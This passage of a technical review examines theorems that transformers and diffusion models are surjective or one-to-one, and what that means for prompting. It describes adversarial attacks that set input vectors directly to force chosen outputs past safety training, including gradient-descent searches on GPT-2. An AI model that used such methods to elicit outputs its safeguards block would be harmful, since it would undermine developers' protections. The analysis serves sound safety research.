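The argument requires continuity, so the small constant that software adds to the divisor in LN matters. The paper leaves it out and says that this doesn't affect the proofs. But with two inputs and no scale or shift, LN without the constant gives (1, −1) whenever x1 > x2 and (−1, 1) whenever x1 < x2. If f passes these values on unchanged, the two entries of g(x) always differ by more than 2, and the output (0.6, 0) is unreachable. Adding the constant makes LN continuous, so the theorem does hold for networks as people build them.

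### From building blocks to whole models

GPT-style transformers, the standard design for language models, consist of attention layers and small two-layer networks, all with pre-layer normalization. By the theorem on pre-layer normalization, each of these components is surjective. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so for any list of output vectors, some list of input vectors produces it. Training cannot change this, because the theorem holds for all weights.

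Jiang and Haghtalab extend the result to diffusion models that are random only at the start. Each step adds a correction to the current image, and they argue that the correction is bounded because the network that computes it typically normalizes its input. It follows that every image can be produced from some starting noise. They similarly prove that, for one type of robot controller, almost every sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observations.

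In all three cases, C is the set of all real vectors, including ones that may never occur in practice. A diffusion model normally draws its starting noise from a bell curve, so the noise that produces a given image may be too unlikely ever to come up. A robot's sensors have limited ranges, and the required observations may lie outside them.

Even a language model that can produce every output vector may be unable to give every token the highest score. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and each has its own vector. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its output vector with the token's vector. Suppose there are three tokens, with the one-number vectors −1, 0 and 1. For an output b, their scores are −b, 0 and b, so the middle token never scores higher than both of the others. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore limit their claim to tokens whose vectors extend farther than all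 the others in some direction. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) describes a related limit, the softmax bottleneck, which restricts a model's next-token probabilities to a small part of all possible distributions.

Another gap appears when the model writes more than one token, because each output affects the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if a transformer received its own output vector as its next input, the map from the first input to the pair of consecutive outputs could never be surjective. A transformer shifts the vector at each position by at most a fixed distance, so the second output would always lie within that distance of the first.

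They also tested the theorem on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Using gradient descent, they found input vectors that produced all 45 texts they tried: 20 sentences from newspaper articles published in 2025 and 25 strings of random words. They could choose a separate input vector for every output token, so the input had as much freedom as the output. They reasonably conclude that in a copyright dispute, getting a model to reproduce a protected sentence from an unusual input doesn't prove that the sentence was in its training data.

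### Is the vulnerability unavoidable?

According to the paper's abstract, the results shed light on generative models' "unavoidable vulnerability to a broad class of adversarial attacks". The theorem does show that training cannot make any output vector unreachable for someone who can set a model's input vectors directly, as people can with downloadable models. But most users can only type text, and Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't directly apply to text prompts.

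Surjectivity is also weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A text editor can display every sentence, because it displays whatever the user types. Jiang and Haghtalab make the same point about the identity function, and add that someone who has to specify the whole output learns nothing from receiving it. They are more concerned about robots, since someone might know exactly which movement would cause harm. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on safety training alone and should consider filtering outputs. That advice is sensible with or without the theorem, since a filter can stop the system from releasing an output that the model can produce.

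The theorem does not show how to find the input, because it relies on Brouwer's theorem, which proves that a fixed point exists without locating it. It also does not estimate how much computation a search would take. The searches on GPT-2 took about 10 seconds per token, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to succeed. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that worst-case difficulty offers little reassurance, since an attacker needs to succeed only some of the time.

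### When only real prompts are admissible

If C contains only text prompts, however, almost every output vector has no admissible input. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts, and they can produce only finitely many output vectors.

A suitable list of vectors may stop working when each vector is rounded to the nearest token. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports this failure for soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that people optimize for a particular task. The vectors tend to lie far from any token's vector. Rounding them produces gibberish and removes all the improvement that the soft prompt had brought.

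People usually care about the text of an answer rather than its exact vectors. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that there are too few prompts much shorter than the answer to produce every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of up to 10 tokens and about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens. If the model always picks the most likely token, each prompt gives one answer, so at most about one answer in 10⁴⁷ is reachable. Choosing tokens at random hardly helps, because each prompt can give at most two different answers at least half the time.

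This argument holds for every language model, but it doesn't apply when the prompt can be longer than the answer. A model that reliably followed the instruction "repeat the following text" could produce any answer that fits in its prompt. Whether a given model does so depends on its training, and the surjectivity theorem doesn't settle it.

Yu and colleagues also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt of limited length makes a transformer give a chosen answer, even to a single question. Their proof encodes a 3SAT problem, as does the proof for ReLU networks.

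*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes another limit, for a single attention layer. When a prompt of k tokens has to counteract existing text, some outputs are unreachable if a measure of the conflict exceeds k times a constant, so longer prompts reach more outputs.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used ordinary prompts to ask small language models for text with a measurable property, then told the models how far off they were. Because prompts are discrete, the reachable values of a continuous property can have gaps, so the researchers counted near misses as hits. One task was to write a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters. The researchers estimated that after five rounds, Gemma3-4B could reach 61% of that range from nearly all starting conversations, while Qwen3-4B could reach only 7%.

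These percentages apply only to the prompts in the experiment. In another task, the models had to write with a given degree of formality. The team checked by hand that suitable prompts existed even for the extremes, but none of the three models covered the whole range without examples in the prompt.

### Different prompts, different states, same answer

A surjective function has at least one input for every output, whereas a one-to-one function has at most one. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that language models are almost surely one-to-one applies to the state at the last token, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Sutter, Minder and colleagues had already shown a similar result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for untrained models and for the vectors at all positions taken together.

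The proof compares two prompts and treats the distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses only very smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a weight setting that gives the two prompts different states, so random starting weights have zero probability of giving them the same state. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because a step can stretch or bend a region of weight settings but almost never flattens it to zero volume. Because there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

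They also compared the states of about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no matches, counting any distance below 0.000001 as a match. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the last layer was 0.62.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and on a computer it can't hold for every prompt. The state of Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 numbers, usually stored in 16 bits each, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than states, so some prompts must share a state. Such pairs are presumably far too rare to turn up in a sample. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found none at full precision or with states rounded to 8 bits per number, but found a few at 4 bits.

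Different states can still lead to the same answer. In the running example, (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) give different values of y, 0.6 and 0.8, but the same label, "far apart". In a language model, every state in a region gives the highest score to the same token. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", an enormous number of prompts must share each answer, even if every prompt produces a different state.

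*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from states to next-token probabilities, but prompts that produce different probabilities can still produce the same answer. One prompt might give "yes" a probability of 0.91 and another 0.92, but a model that picks the most likely token answers "yes" to both. Yu and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a simplified transformer. If a long enough prompt makes the model give a certain answer to one question, it will be almost as likely to give that answer to any other question with the same length and last token.

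The one-to-one theorem also doesn't conflict with surjectivity, because the two results use different sets of admissible inputs. If the inputs are text prompts, at most one prompt produces a given state, and almost every vector is produced by none. If the inputs can be any real vectors, infinitely many sequences of two or more vectors produce each state, because the user can choose all but the last vector freely and, by Brouwer's argument, some last vector will then produce the state.

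*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that knowing there is only one possible prompt doesn't make it easy to find. Nikolaou and colleagues can recover a prompt efficiently if they have the model's state at every position. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so they can identify the tokens one at a time. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. An invertibility query gives even less information, because it specifies only the answer and none of the model's states.
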